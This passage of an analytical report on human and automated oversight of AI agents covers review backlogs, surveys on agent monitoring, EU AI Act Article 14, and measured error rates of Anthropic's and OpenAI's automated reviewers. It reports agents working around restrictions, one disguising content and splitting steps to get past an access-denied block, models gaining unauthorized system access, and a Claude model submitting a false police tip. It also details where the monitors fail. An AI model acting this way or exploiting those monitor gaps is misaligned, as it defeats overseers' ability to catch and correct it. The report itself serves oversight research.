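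Submissions more than doubled despite the new rules. The rules may have had little effect, or there might have been 3,000 submissions without them. Any paper without a video by November 16 also counts as withdrawn, so the committee may have fewer than 1,665 to review. The committee could provide a better test after February by reporting how long reviewers spent on each paper and how many serious errors they missed.

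These rules don't change why people want to submit so many papers. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) recalls a saying about university managers, "Deans can't read but they can count." As long as a longer publication list helps people get jobs, they will use AI to lengthen theirs. A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. This would reduce the reward for writing a fourth paper, which may do more to reduce submissions to STOC than a limit of five. The proposal depends on other universities doing the same, because a candidate will still write 12 papers if half the employers count them.

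### Floods of security reports

Overload at the US National Vulnerability Database appeared as a backlog, because the database has no deadline like STOC's. Companies use the database to decide which security flaws to fix first. Others report the flaws, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, adds details such as their severity and the products they affect. In early 2024 NIST cut back this analysis sharply, and thousands of entries piled up. NIST blamed the growing number of flaws and a change in support from other agencies, which reduced its capacity.

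NIST brought in a contractor and worked faster. In 2025 it analyzed nearly 42,000 software flaws, more than in any earlier year, but reports still arrived faster than it could analyze them. In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyze every flaw. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are already exploiting, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software it considers critical. It still lists the others but doesn't schedule them for analysis.

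NIST created slack by openly lowering its performance target, which is better than analyzing every flaw badly. But a small company that relies on less prominent software now has to judge the severity of a flaw itself or pay somebody to do it. The policy also depends on sorting the flaws correctly before anyone has studied them in detail.

Paying for reports of security flaws created a different problem for curl, a free, open-source program for transferring data over the internet. The project had offered rewards since 2019. Daniel Stenberg, who leads it, said that more than 15% of reports used to describe a real flaw, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. Many of the others were plausible nonsense written with AI. The small team went from reading about seven reports to find each real flaw to reading about 20.

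Stenberg ended the rewards at the end of January 2026, though curl continued to accept reports. The change removed the reason to send in many guesses in the hope that one was right. It also took income away from honest researchers, who had found 87 confirmed flaws and earned more than $100,000 over the life of the program. Some may now spend their time elsewhere.

By that spring, Stenberg said he was getting less nonsense but still a lot of reports, many of them very good, and they took up hours of his day. Better AI probably accounted for some of the improvement, along with the end of the rewards. A good report also creates work that a bad one doesn't, because the team has to fix the flaw it describes. Filtering out worthless submissions won't help an institution that receives more worthwhile ones than it can handle.

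### A false tip in Philadelphia

In all of the cases above, somebody knew there was a problem within minutes, or at least before the next deadline. But when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July 2026, Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

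Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company described the impact as minimal. The Philadelphia tip was recorded as spam, so it probably did little harm, but a more convincing one could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person.

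A website accepts a form in about a second, so no employee watching the screen could reliably have stopped this submission. But the model's speed doesn't explain a delay of two months. The failure was in the time it took to notice, which is the first term in the tempo condition. Extra reviewers do least to shorten that term if nobody has told them where to look. The two months also include the time Anthropic took to tell the police after it found the tip. Better monitoring would shorten only the time to find the tip, while a fixed deadline for notifying outsiders would shorten the time to report it.

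Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a strict form of sandboxing. This makes the evaluations less realistic, because they can't test how an agent would behave on real websites. Anthropic could restore some of that realism with simulated sites, but someone would have to build and maintain them.

Late detection also lets small mistakes accumulate. An agent that sent one false tip a day would have sent about 60 before anyone discovered the first.

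## What organizations report about overseeing agents, and what the law requires

Anthropic knew which models it was testing when the false tip came to light, but many organizations would first have to find out which agents they have. Several surveys in 2026 covered this, but companies that sell products for controlling agents paid for most of them.

### How many agents anyone monitors

*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) states that organizations report 82% confidence in governing their agents but actively monitor only 47.1% of them. The paper credits both figures to a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that promotes secure cloud computing. The Alliance's announcement of the survey results doesn't include this pair of figures. In the announcement, 68% of respondents had high confidence that they could see their agents, and 82% had discovered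 in the past year agents they didn't know about. The source of the 82% confidence figure is unclear.

The 47% probably comes from a different survey and means the opposite. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, reports that 47% of agents are *not* actively monitored and secured. The polling firm Opinion Matters surveyed 750 technology executives and managers for Gravitee in December 2025, at American and British companies with at least 250 employees. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) covers the same survey but gives the unmonitored share as 53%, so someone seems to have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares.

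Other survey figures are more consistent with 47% of agents being unmonitored than with 53%. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) reports unmonitored shares by industry ranging from 42% in healthcare to 50% in manufacturing. Gravitee also estimates that 1.5 million agents are at risk. It multiplied an average of 36.9 agents per company by about 85,000 companies to get 3.1 million agents, then took 47% of that. Using 53% would have given about 1.7 million.

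Either way, the people Gravitee asked reported that about half of the agents lack monitoring, but they may not have been able to tell. Suppose a company knows of 40 agents and monitors 30 of them. Its technology chief will report that 75% are monitored. If employees have set up another 20 without telling anyone, the true figure is 50%. "Monitored" could also include agents whose logs nobody opens. Knight Capital's order router, for example, would have counted as monitored on the morning that staff were sent 97 emails they didn't read.

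### Who could stop one

ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people who work in fields such as auditing, cybersecurity and privacy. More than half (56%) didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour, but a full hour would have been too slow for Knight, which lost $460 million in 45 minutes. ISACA reported separately that only 12% said their organization has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly.

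The poll asked about AI systems in general, and ISACA sells training and credentials in AI auditing. Its respondents also aren't always the people who would shut a system down. A privacy officer may not know how fast the engineers can disconnect one, so the 56% probably overstates how many organizations couldn't do it quickly. But the privacy officer may be the first to notice a leak, and would then need to know whom to call.

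ISACA also asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm. The most common answer was the board or executives, at 28%, while 20% didn't know. Being responsible for harm doesn't give a board the power to prevent it, since a board that meets every two months can't stop an agent between meetings.

Software could keep pace with agents, but few organizations seem to use it that way. When an agent exceeds its permitted scope, 38% of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents require a human to approve the action, 24% require a log entry and 11% block the action automatically. Kiteworks' *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys* reports that 21% of 459 organizations can automatically cut off a misbehaving agent's access. Kiteworks sells data security software and ran that survey itself.

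### Why confidence is a poor measure

People's confidence depends heavily on what they are asked about. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey for Cequence Security, and Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) covers security executives. Cequence and Okta both sell security products.

| Survey | Respondents | What they were confident about | Share confident |
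|---|---|---|---|
| SecureWorld | 202 IT and security leaders | Their agents have no more access than they need | 94% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | They can see their agents | 68% |
| Okta | 306 security executives | They can identify all their agents | 47% |

In the Cequence survey, only 33% of respondents had verified that their agents' access was limited. The others had not checked, though their agents' access may also be limited.

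At least half of the Alliance's respondents were confident that they could see their agents despite having found unknown ones within the year, since the two groups (68% and 82% of respondents) must overlap by at least 50 percentage points. Token Security, which sells agent security and paid for the survey, benefits if readers conclude that these respondents are overconfident. Some may be. But a company with good detection tools will find unknown agents because it looks for them, and so has some reason for confidence, while a company that never looks will find none and may feel just as safe.

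A drill would be more informative. One team could start ten harmless agents without telling the security staff, then count how many the staff find within a week and time how long they take to shut each one down. The drill would have the same drawbacks as planting errors in a review queue.

### Coordination between departments in German agencies

Surveys reveal little about how departments work together, and the most direct evidence is a small interview study. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six officials from six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal) for about 30 minutes each in February and March 2025. The officials had volunteered through a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated. They talked largely about ordinary digital projects, and Schmitz and colleagues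 combined their answers with a literature review to work out what agents would change.

In these agencies, data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility each belong to a separate unit or official with considerable authority, including the power to veto projects. Project teams consult them at specific points, such as when a project starts, uses a new kind of data or moves from a trial to an internal prototype. Oversight mostly stops after approval. Interviewees often described the relationship as adversarial, and some said they cut back their projects before showing them to the compliance units.

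An agent fits badly into this arrangement because it can produce such events every day. An agent that answers questions about building permits might consult the land registry for the first time on Monday and open a file containing medical information on Tuesday. If each event needs two weeks of approval, the agent will hardly ever work, but if nobody treats these actions as events, nobody checks them.

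Schmitz and colleagues conclude that oversight has to be continuous, and that the departments that use agents must do much of it themselves. This is Galbraith's argument for lateral relations. But the same interviewees said that staff outside the digital units had few digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw new duties as a burden. A caseworker who relies on the agent to get through her files may also be slow to find fault with it. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want to keep some central oversight, and compare the combination to a matrix organization, the most elaborate form of lateral relations on Galbraith's list.

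Some interviewees had worked in steering teams that included compliance experts, or in informal networks of AI specialists from different units. They reported more successful projects and fewer compliance problems. This agrees with the older studies of hospitals and manufacturers, but a project can also go smoothly because reviewers have stopped objecting. The study did not count the errors that joint teams and separate units caught. It also can't establish how common these experiences are, because it interviewed only six volunteers from one country.

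### Links between organizations

Institutions can also place reviewers in each other's offices or tell each other about incidents. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes recent examples of both at AI laboratories.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and OpenAI committed to doing the same. These evaluators would resemble the risk officer who sits with the support team, but they wouldn't be company staff. These promises aren't yet evidence that such reviewers catch more problems.

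The evidence on sharing incidents comes from a single case. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents were behind the breach at Hugging Face, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic already had the transcripts, and OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to search them. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about such incidents, including embarrassment and lawsuits, so it would be unwise to depend on voluntary disclosure.

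### Whether more layers mean less control

The German agencies had plenty of people who could block a project and few who watched it afterward. Adding another committee might not help. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that it can even make things worse, and distinguishes the visible apparatus of governance, such as committees, policies and audits, from an organization's actual ability to change or stop an AI system. As regulation increases, Frimpong expects the apparatus to grow while the ability shrinks, for four reasons:

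- Authority is split among departments such as legal, compliance and security.
- Some of the new bodies exist mainly to look responsible, and can advise but not veto.
- Organizations depend more on outside vendors, whose systems they can't fully inspect or control.
- People with overlapping duties hesitate to act, and each extra procedure takes time.

Frimpong offers six propositions and no data, and describes them as exploratory. The fourth, that added layers slow intervention, is the most relevant here and would be fairly easy to test. A company could time how long it takes to stop an agent in a drill before and after it creates a new committee. Comparing companies wouldn't settle the question, because those with the riskiest systems may have both the most committees and the most trouble controlling those systems.

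Extra layers of oversight slow a stop if every layer must agree to it, but not if any one layer can order it. Suppose a bank's lending agent handles 200 applications an hour and starts rejecting good applicants. If technology, compliance, legal and the lending department must each approve a pause in turn, and each takes two hours, the agent will decide another 1,600 applications before it stops. If any department can pause it alone and all are alerted at once, the agent will decide at most 400. Adding a fifth department under the second rule could speed up the stop but not slow it. However, that rule would also lead to more needless pauses, since a single overly cautious department could order one.

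Knight Capital is a counterexample to the idea that formal procedures get in the way, because it had no procedure for disconnecting a malfunctioning system. Frimpong doesn't oppose regulation, and recommends giving someone a clear veto and direct access to technical information.

### Authority, independence and time

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, meaning that a system can be stopped, from institutional control, meaning that identifiable people are in a position to decide to stop it. They say those people need information, authority, independence and enough time to change the outcome.

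The promised evaluators fall short of this standard. They would have access, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervisors also have independent funding and a series of increasingly strong powers, up to acting against the bank. They propose that laboratories pay into a common fund, so that none pays its own supervisor, and that the supervisor be able to halt a short, published list of actions, such as letting agents operate outside a sandbox.

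An outside supervisor whom the laboratory can't fire is freer to object than an engineer who works on the system, but may take longer to understand what is happening. Permanent access reduces this delay, though years in the same building may also make the supervisor more sympathetic to the laboratory. Supervisors also don't always use their powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss supervisor FINMA, which raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023 but never used its strongest power.

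Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each laboratory publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance, to show whether reviewers have enough time. If building takes 90 days and checking takes 120, a single team that reviews every model in turn will fall another 30 days behind with each one. They treat the comparison as a warning sign and not as a threshold, because a quick review can be better than a slow one. A laboratory could also improve its numbers by starting to time the building late, so they want the supervisor to record both times.

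One proposal is a register that lists each agent's owner, its purpose in one line and an expiry date after which the agent stops unless someone renews its entry. Each agent would have only the permissions it needs for that purpose. This scales better than naming a person for every action, because one entry can cover 100,000 refunds. The expiry date would also stop some forgotten agents. Only 21% of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents have a formal process for retiring agents. But the register would miss agents that nobody enters, and owners may renew entries as automatically as they approve commands.

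The argument relies on analogies. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to trading halts, and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. Since they chose the examples, this doesn't show how often such a start succeeds. They acknowledge that the theories they draw on don't establish that their measures would work.

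### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions a legal duty. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Companies that provide such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. To the extent that is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

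- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Article 26 adds that organizations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article limits how many cases one person may oversee. A company could therefore appoint one well-trained overseer for 10,000 decisions a day, although a regulator could object that such oversight isn't effective. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, since it doesn't necessarily prevent the bias.

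These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is December 2, 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For high-risk systems built into products, Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the date as August 2, 2028. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks agents can complete will grow more than twentyfold during the 16-month delay for stand-alone systems.

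Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then, because the classification depends mainly on what a system is used for. An agent that ranks job applicants is likely to be covered, but one that writes code or pays invoices usually won't be, however fast it works.

Automated review probably can't satisfy Article 14 on its own, because the article requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system. But the article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and it lets oversight measures vary with the system's risk, autonomy and context. An automated reviewer can therefore help make human oversight effective. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have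 separately confirmed it.

An employer might use an agent to screen 5,000 job applications and an automated reviewer to pick out 100 doubtful rejections for a recruiter to check. This arrangement could comply if the recruiter understands how the reviewer chooses, can open the other applications and can reverse any rejection. If she sees only the 100 and has an hour to check them, she has 36 seconds for each, and her oversight would be hard to call effective.

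## Tests of automated reviewers

The recruiter in that example relies on an automated reviewer to flag doubtful rejections. If it fails to flag the rejection of a well-qualified applicant, she will probably never open the file. She therefore needs to know how many bad decisions it misses and how many good ones it flags. The most detailed such figures come from companies that use automated reviewers to check coding agents.

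### How auto mode checks an action

Auto mode checks a coding agent's actions before they take effect. What happens depends on the kind of action, as Anthropic explains:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead unchecked.
- Edits to files in the project folder also go ahead, because developers can inspect and reverse them later.
- A language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, allows or blocks everything else, including system commands, web requests and work handed to another agent.

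Users can exempt specific commands from the check, but auto mode suspends rules as broad as "allow any Python program".

The classifier reads the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. It doesn't get the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also doesn't get the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have hidden instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding this material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. But without it, if the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

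The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover deleting or leaking data, weakening security, running untrusted code and interfering with other people's work. Many such actions are fine if the user asked for them, so the classifier also has to judge what she authorized. If she says "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), the agent shouldn't delete the copies on the shared server, because she may have meant only those on her own computer.

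To save time and money, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions that check flags. In March 2026, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of safe actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. For a company whose agents take 100,000 safe actions a day, that is about 8,100 fewer needless blocks. But the full process also let through more than twice as many risky actions, 17% compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone.

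When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it shuts the agent down.

This limit matters because an agent that keeps trying gets several chances. If the classifier misses each dangerous command with a probability of 17%, independently of the others, an agent that tries one after another has a 43% chance of getting one through before the third block. The real chance should be lower, because a classifier that blocks one version of a command will probably block similar ones, and the agent usually finds a safer way. But the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October show that its models sometimes work around a restriction instead.

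### Error rates on different tests

The classifier's error rate varies enormously with the test.

| Date | Test | Harmful actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 10,000 real actions by agents at Anthropic | Not measured | 0.4% |
| March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | Not measured |
| March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
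| April 2026 | Ambiguous requests, all actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| April 2026 | Ambiguous requests, only actions the classifier checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| August 2026 | Synthetic attacks, before improvements | 12% | Not reported |
| August 2026 | Synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |

The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognize.

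In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

The April figures come from Ji and colleagues, who deliberately made the requests ambiguous and warn against comparing their results with the 17%, which comes from ordinary work. Among the actions it checked, the classifier blocked about 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the safe ones, so on this test it failed to distinguish between them. Making it stricter or more lenient wouldn't solve that. A company whose employees often give agents vague instructions should test the classifier on its own requests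 before relying on Anthropic's figures.

For the August test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mostly by giving it more information, such as whether code is about to go to a public or a private location. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

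That is good evidence that the improvements work on unfamiliar attacks. But the 7% makes the new version look slightly better than it is, because it includes the attacks Anthropic used to make the improvements. Anthropic cautions that these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% isn't an estimate for real use. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the new version blocks more safe actions.

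Another August test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of 720 attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test could show almost nothing about what auto mode adds. The effect of an automated reviewer was clearer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results, so its current figures may differ.

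### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. Its safety software had flagged sessions from May and June 2026 for review, and a language model graded the harm in each from 0 to 10. A score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for was graded 7 or higher in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

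These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the software flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the software flagged 100 in manual mode and 400 in auto mode. Serious harm would then have occurred in about six manual sessions and ten auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have done worse overall. If the software had flagged the same number of sessions in each mode, auto mode would have done better.

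Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may prefer to approve each command, so manual sessions may have contained more serious harm because the work was riskier. All the sessions came from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and these users may not be typical. The grading is another weakness. A language model judged whether the user had asked for the harmful action, and the classifier often gets this wrong. A grader that makes the same mistake would count some of auto mode's misses as harm the user requested.

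A better study would assign the mode at random and grade a random sample of all sessions. Serious harm is rare, so the sample would have to be large, and some users would have to accept a mode they hadn't chosen.

Anthropic describes individual harms that auto mode prevented at the company. In one case, an agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Preventing one such loss could justify many needless blocks, but such examples don't show how many similar commands got through.

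### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI built a different kind of reviewer for the coding agents its employees use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), in March a language model reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their end. It read the entire session, including the agent's written reasoning, assigned any suspicious behavior a category and a severity level, and sent suspicious cases to people.

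Anthropic hides the agent's reasoning from its classifier, while OpenAI's monitor reads it. Hiding the reasoning prevents the agent from using it to persuade the reviewer, but reading it may reveal a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary, and an institution could use both.

Over five months, OpenAI's system monitored tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from employees testing the system. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

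In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into small steps so that no single step looked bad, but eventually switched to a permitted method. A reviewer that looked at each step in isolation could have missed the attempts to get around the block. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the behavior. Rewriting them made similar incidents less common but didn't end them.

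Rewriting the instructions is a good use of slow review, because it improves every later session. But a check after the session can't prevent harm during it. If an agent deletes a file in the first minute of a six-hour session, the alert may arrive six and a half hours later. OpenAI has said faster reviews could eventually allow checks before an action takes effect.

The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. If they had reported 30, this would suggest it misses fewer than about 10% of similar incidents. But employees report only what they notice, and the incidents they don't notice are the main reason to have a monitor. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real use.

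The system has grown since then. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists four automated layers: probes that read signals inside the model, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, and a further automated investigation. People respond to what these layers find. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a METR report, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the system's coverage as of July 21, before OpenAI had finished changes already under way.

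OpenAI also offers monitoring to companies that build agents on its models. The monitoring checks an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent continues to work, and can stop the conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and advises companies to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

### How much human work this saves

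If "tens of millions" of sessions means 20 million and a person needs five minutes to review each, reviewing them all would take almost 1.7 million hours. A reviewer with six productive hours a day has about 630 hours in five months, so OpenAI would need around 2,650 reviewers. Two reviewers could handle the 1,000 moderate alerts in the same period if each alert took an hour. The monitor would have cut the human work by more than 99.9%, though the reduction would be smaller if people also read lower-severity alerts.

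The ten reviewers in the earlier example can handle 720 cases a day, while their institution's agents take 100,000 actions. If auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of those actions and sent every block to the team, about 400 false alarms would take up 33 of the team's 60 hours. In practice, far fewer would reach a person because the agent usually finds another route. The quick check alone would produce 8,500 false alarms, almost twelve times what the team can handle.

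Automated review also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring it introduced in August adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026). If running a company's agents costs $1 million a month, a similar system would add about $200,000. That is a lot of money, but automated review can grow along with the agents' work, which is much harder to do by hiring people.

Some of the time saved by automating command approvals may go to reviewing more code. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. These customers may already have been more productive. But if auto mode caused the increase, a team that spent 80% of its capacity reviewing pull requests would now spend all of it and fall behind. A company that automates command approvals should check whether it has enough people to review the finished code.

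The savings in hours also don't show whether oversight got better. A monitor that never raised an alert would save even more.

### Reviewers that share the agent's mistakes

An automated reviewer may misjudge the same actions that the agent gets wrong. If both models interpret "clean up" too broadly, the agent will delete too much and the reviewer will approve it. Kim and colleagues' finding that models often give the same wrong answer supports this worry. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges favored answers from models similar to themselves, and that the mistakes of more capable models were becoming more alike.

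Extra reviewers help less when they make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 17% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, about 3% of harmful actions get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of the actions the first one missed, 8.5% get past both, which is still half as many as with one reviewer.

Institutions can also make the reviewer less like the agent by using a model from another company, though models from different companies still share many errors. Giving the reviewer different information may help more. Fixed limits, where possible, avoid the problem altogether. For example, a bank can block every payment above $10,000 without using a model to assess each one.

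*Artificial Organisations* describes a writing system whose agents have access to different information. One agent drafts a text from source documents. A fact-checker compares the draft with the sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support. A critic then scores the draft from 0 to 100. The software gives the critic no access to the sources, so it has to judge whether the text makes sense to someone who hasn't read them. A human reviewer, by contrast, can ignore an instruction not to look at something.

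The system completed 69% of the 474 tasks it worked on, at an average cost of $0.29 per completed task. The fact-checker flagged fabrication in 52% of 733 drafts. In the 98 projects with full scores, the critic's score rose by an average of 79% between the first draft and the last.

In one project, the system had to summarize a literature review using only a list of search results. The fact-checker rejected the first draft, which contained invented themes. By the fourth attempt, the agent refused to invent anything and offered four alternatives, and the critic gave this response a high score.

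These results are less impressive than they look. The agents revised each draft until the critic's score reached 85, so a rise in the score was almost guaranteed. The paper treats the nearly even split between accepted and rejected drafts as a sign of quality control, but deciding by coin toss would produce a similar split. No independent experts checked the verdicts, and the paper doesn't compare the system with a single agent doing the whole job. All the agents ran on models from the same family, so they may share errors that giving them separate information can't remove. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under human direction.

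The paper shows that an institution can divide reviewing roles cheaply. It is still unknown whether dividing them catches more errors than one good reviewer with all the information would.

### Weaker models judging stronger ones

A company may want to use a small, cheap model as the reviewer, or an older one it has had time to test, so the agent may be more capable than the model that checks it. In 2025, Engels and colleagues studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, using games in which a weaker model had to oversee a stronger one. They measured the gap between the models in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. For a gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debates, but only about 10% when the overseer had to find a flaw the stronger model had hidden in code.

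In these games the stronger model is trying to win, but most of the actions auto mode is meant to catch come from agents that are trying to help and go too far. A reviewer can notice that a command deletes a database without being as capable as the agent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger, so greater technical ability might not have helped much.

The comparison with the games is more relevant if an agent tries to deceive its reviewer, or if the danger lies in code that only an expert would understand. An institution could respond by restricting what its strongest agents may do, or by paying for an equally strong reviewer. However, a stronger reviewer from the same family may share more of the agent's errors.

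Monitors that read a model's internal activity might avoid some of this, because they don't depend on what the agent writes. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate such activity into text. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. For now they are better used as an extra check that may catch problems others miss.

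### People who lose the skill to handle the rest

If software handles the routine cases, people see only the hard ones and get less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation in 1983. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and knowledge of the situation they need when it fails.

Suppose an engineer used to run database changes herself. An agent now makes them, an automated reviewer checks them, and she hears about two strange cases a month. When the agent damages a table, she has to work out what it was doing and repair the table in a system she no longer knows well.

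Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people who relied on AI lost skills and thought less critically. Much of that research is about other activities, such as writing essays, so it doesn't show how quickly people who oversee agents lose their skills. Routine approvals may not have preserved much skill anyway. Anthropic's testers answered dozens of prompts in a session and got worse at spotting dangerous commands.

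Overseers probably get better practice from doing the work than from approving it, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that they regularly do the underlying task without AI. If the engineer spends half a day a week on this, the company has to count a tenth of her working time as part of the cost of automation. Managers will be tempted to cancel these sessions when the team is busy.

They also suggest having overseers write down their own decision before they see the agent's. This gives overseers practice at judging and makes the agent's proposal less likely to sway them. It would be far too slow for every command but is feasible for the few cases that still reach a person.

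### Checking the checker

An automated reviewer is an AI system that can fail, and so can any model added to check it. People can end this regress by testing the reviewer themselves, which takes much less time than repeating its work. If an expert needs five minutes to judge each of 300 test cases, the test takes 25 hours, no matter how many actions the reviewer handles.

Institutions can test automated reviewers on planted cases or audit a random sample of real ones. Planted cases include Apollo's synthetic attacks and the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of those commands. Planted cases provide a miss rate quickly, but that rate applies only to similar actions. OpenAI's monitor had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier for the monitor than real work in several respects.

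A random audit can find kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. If people read 3,000 randomly chosen OpenAI sessions that the monitor had passed and found no misconduct, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one such session in 1,000 contains any. Among 20 million sessions, that would still allow for almost 20,000 with misconduct. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, they would have to read about 300,000 sessions without finding any misconduct, which would take 40 people five months at five minutes per session.

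Auditors can use their time better by reading more of the sessions where a missed problem is likely or would be serious, such as those that touched customer data or that the monitor almost flagged. They still need some random sessions, because the monitor may be wrong about which ones look suspicious. The actions a reviewer blocks are much easier to audit, because there are few enough for people to read them all.

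OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. Recorded incidents are realistic, but a monitor could do well on them and still miss what a newer agent does.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log. They also suggest giving agents an impossible task, such as summarizing a deleted file, to see whether they admit they can't do it. These tests are useful for any reviewer that relies on agents' reports.

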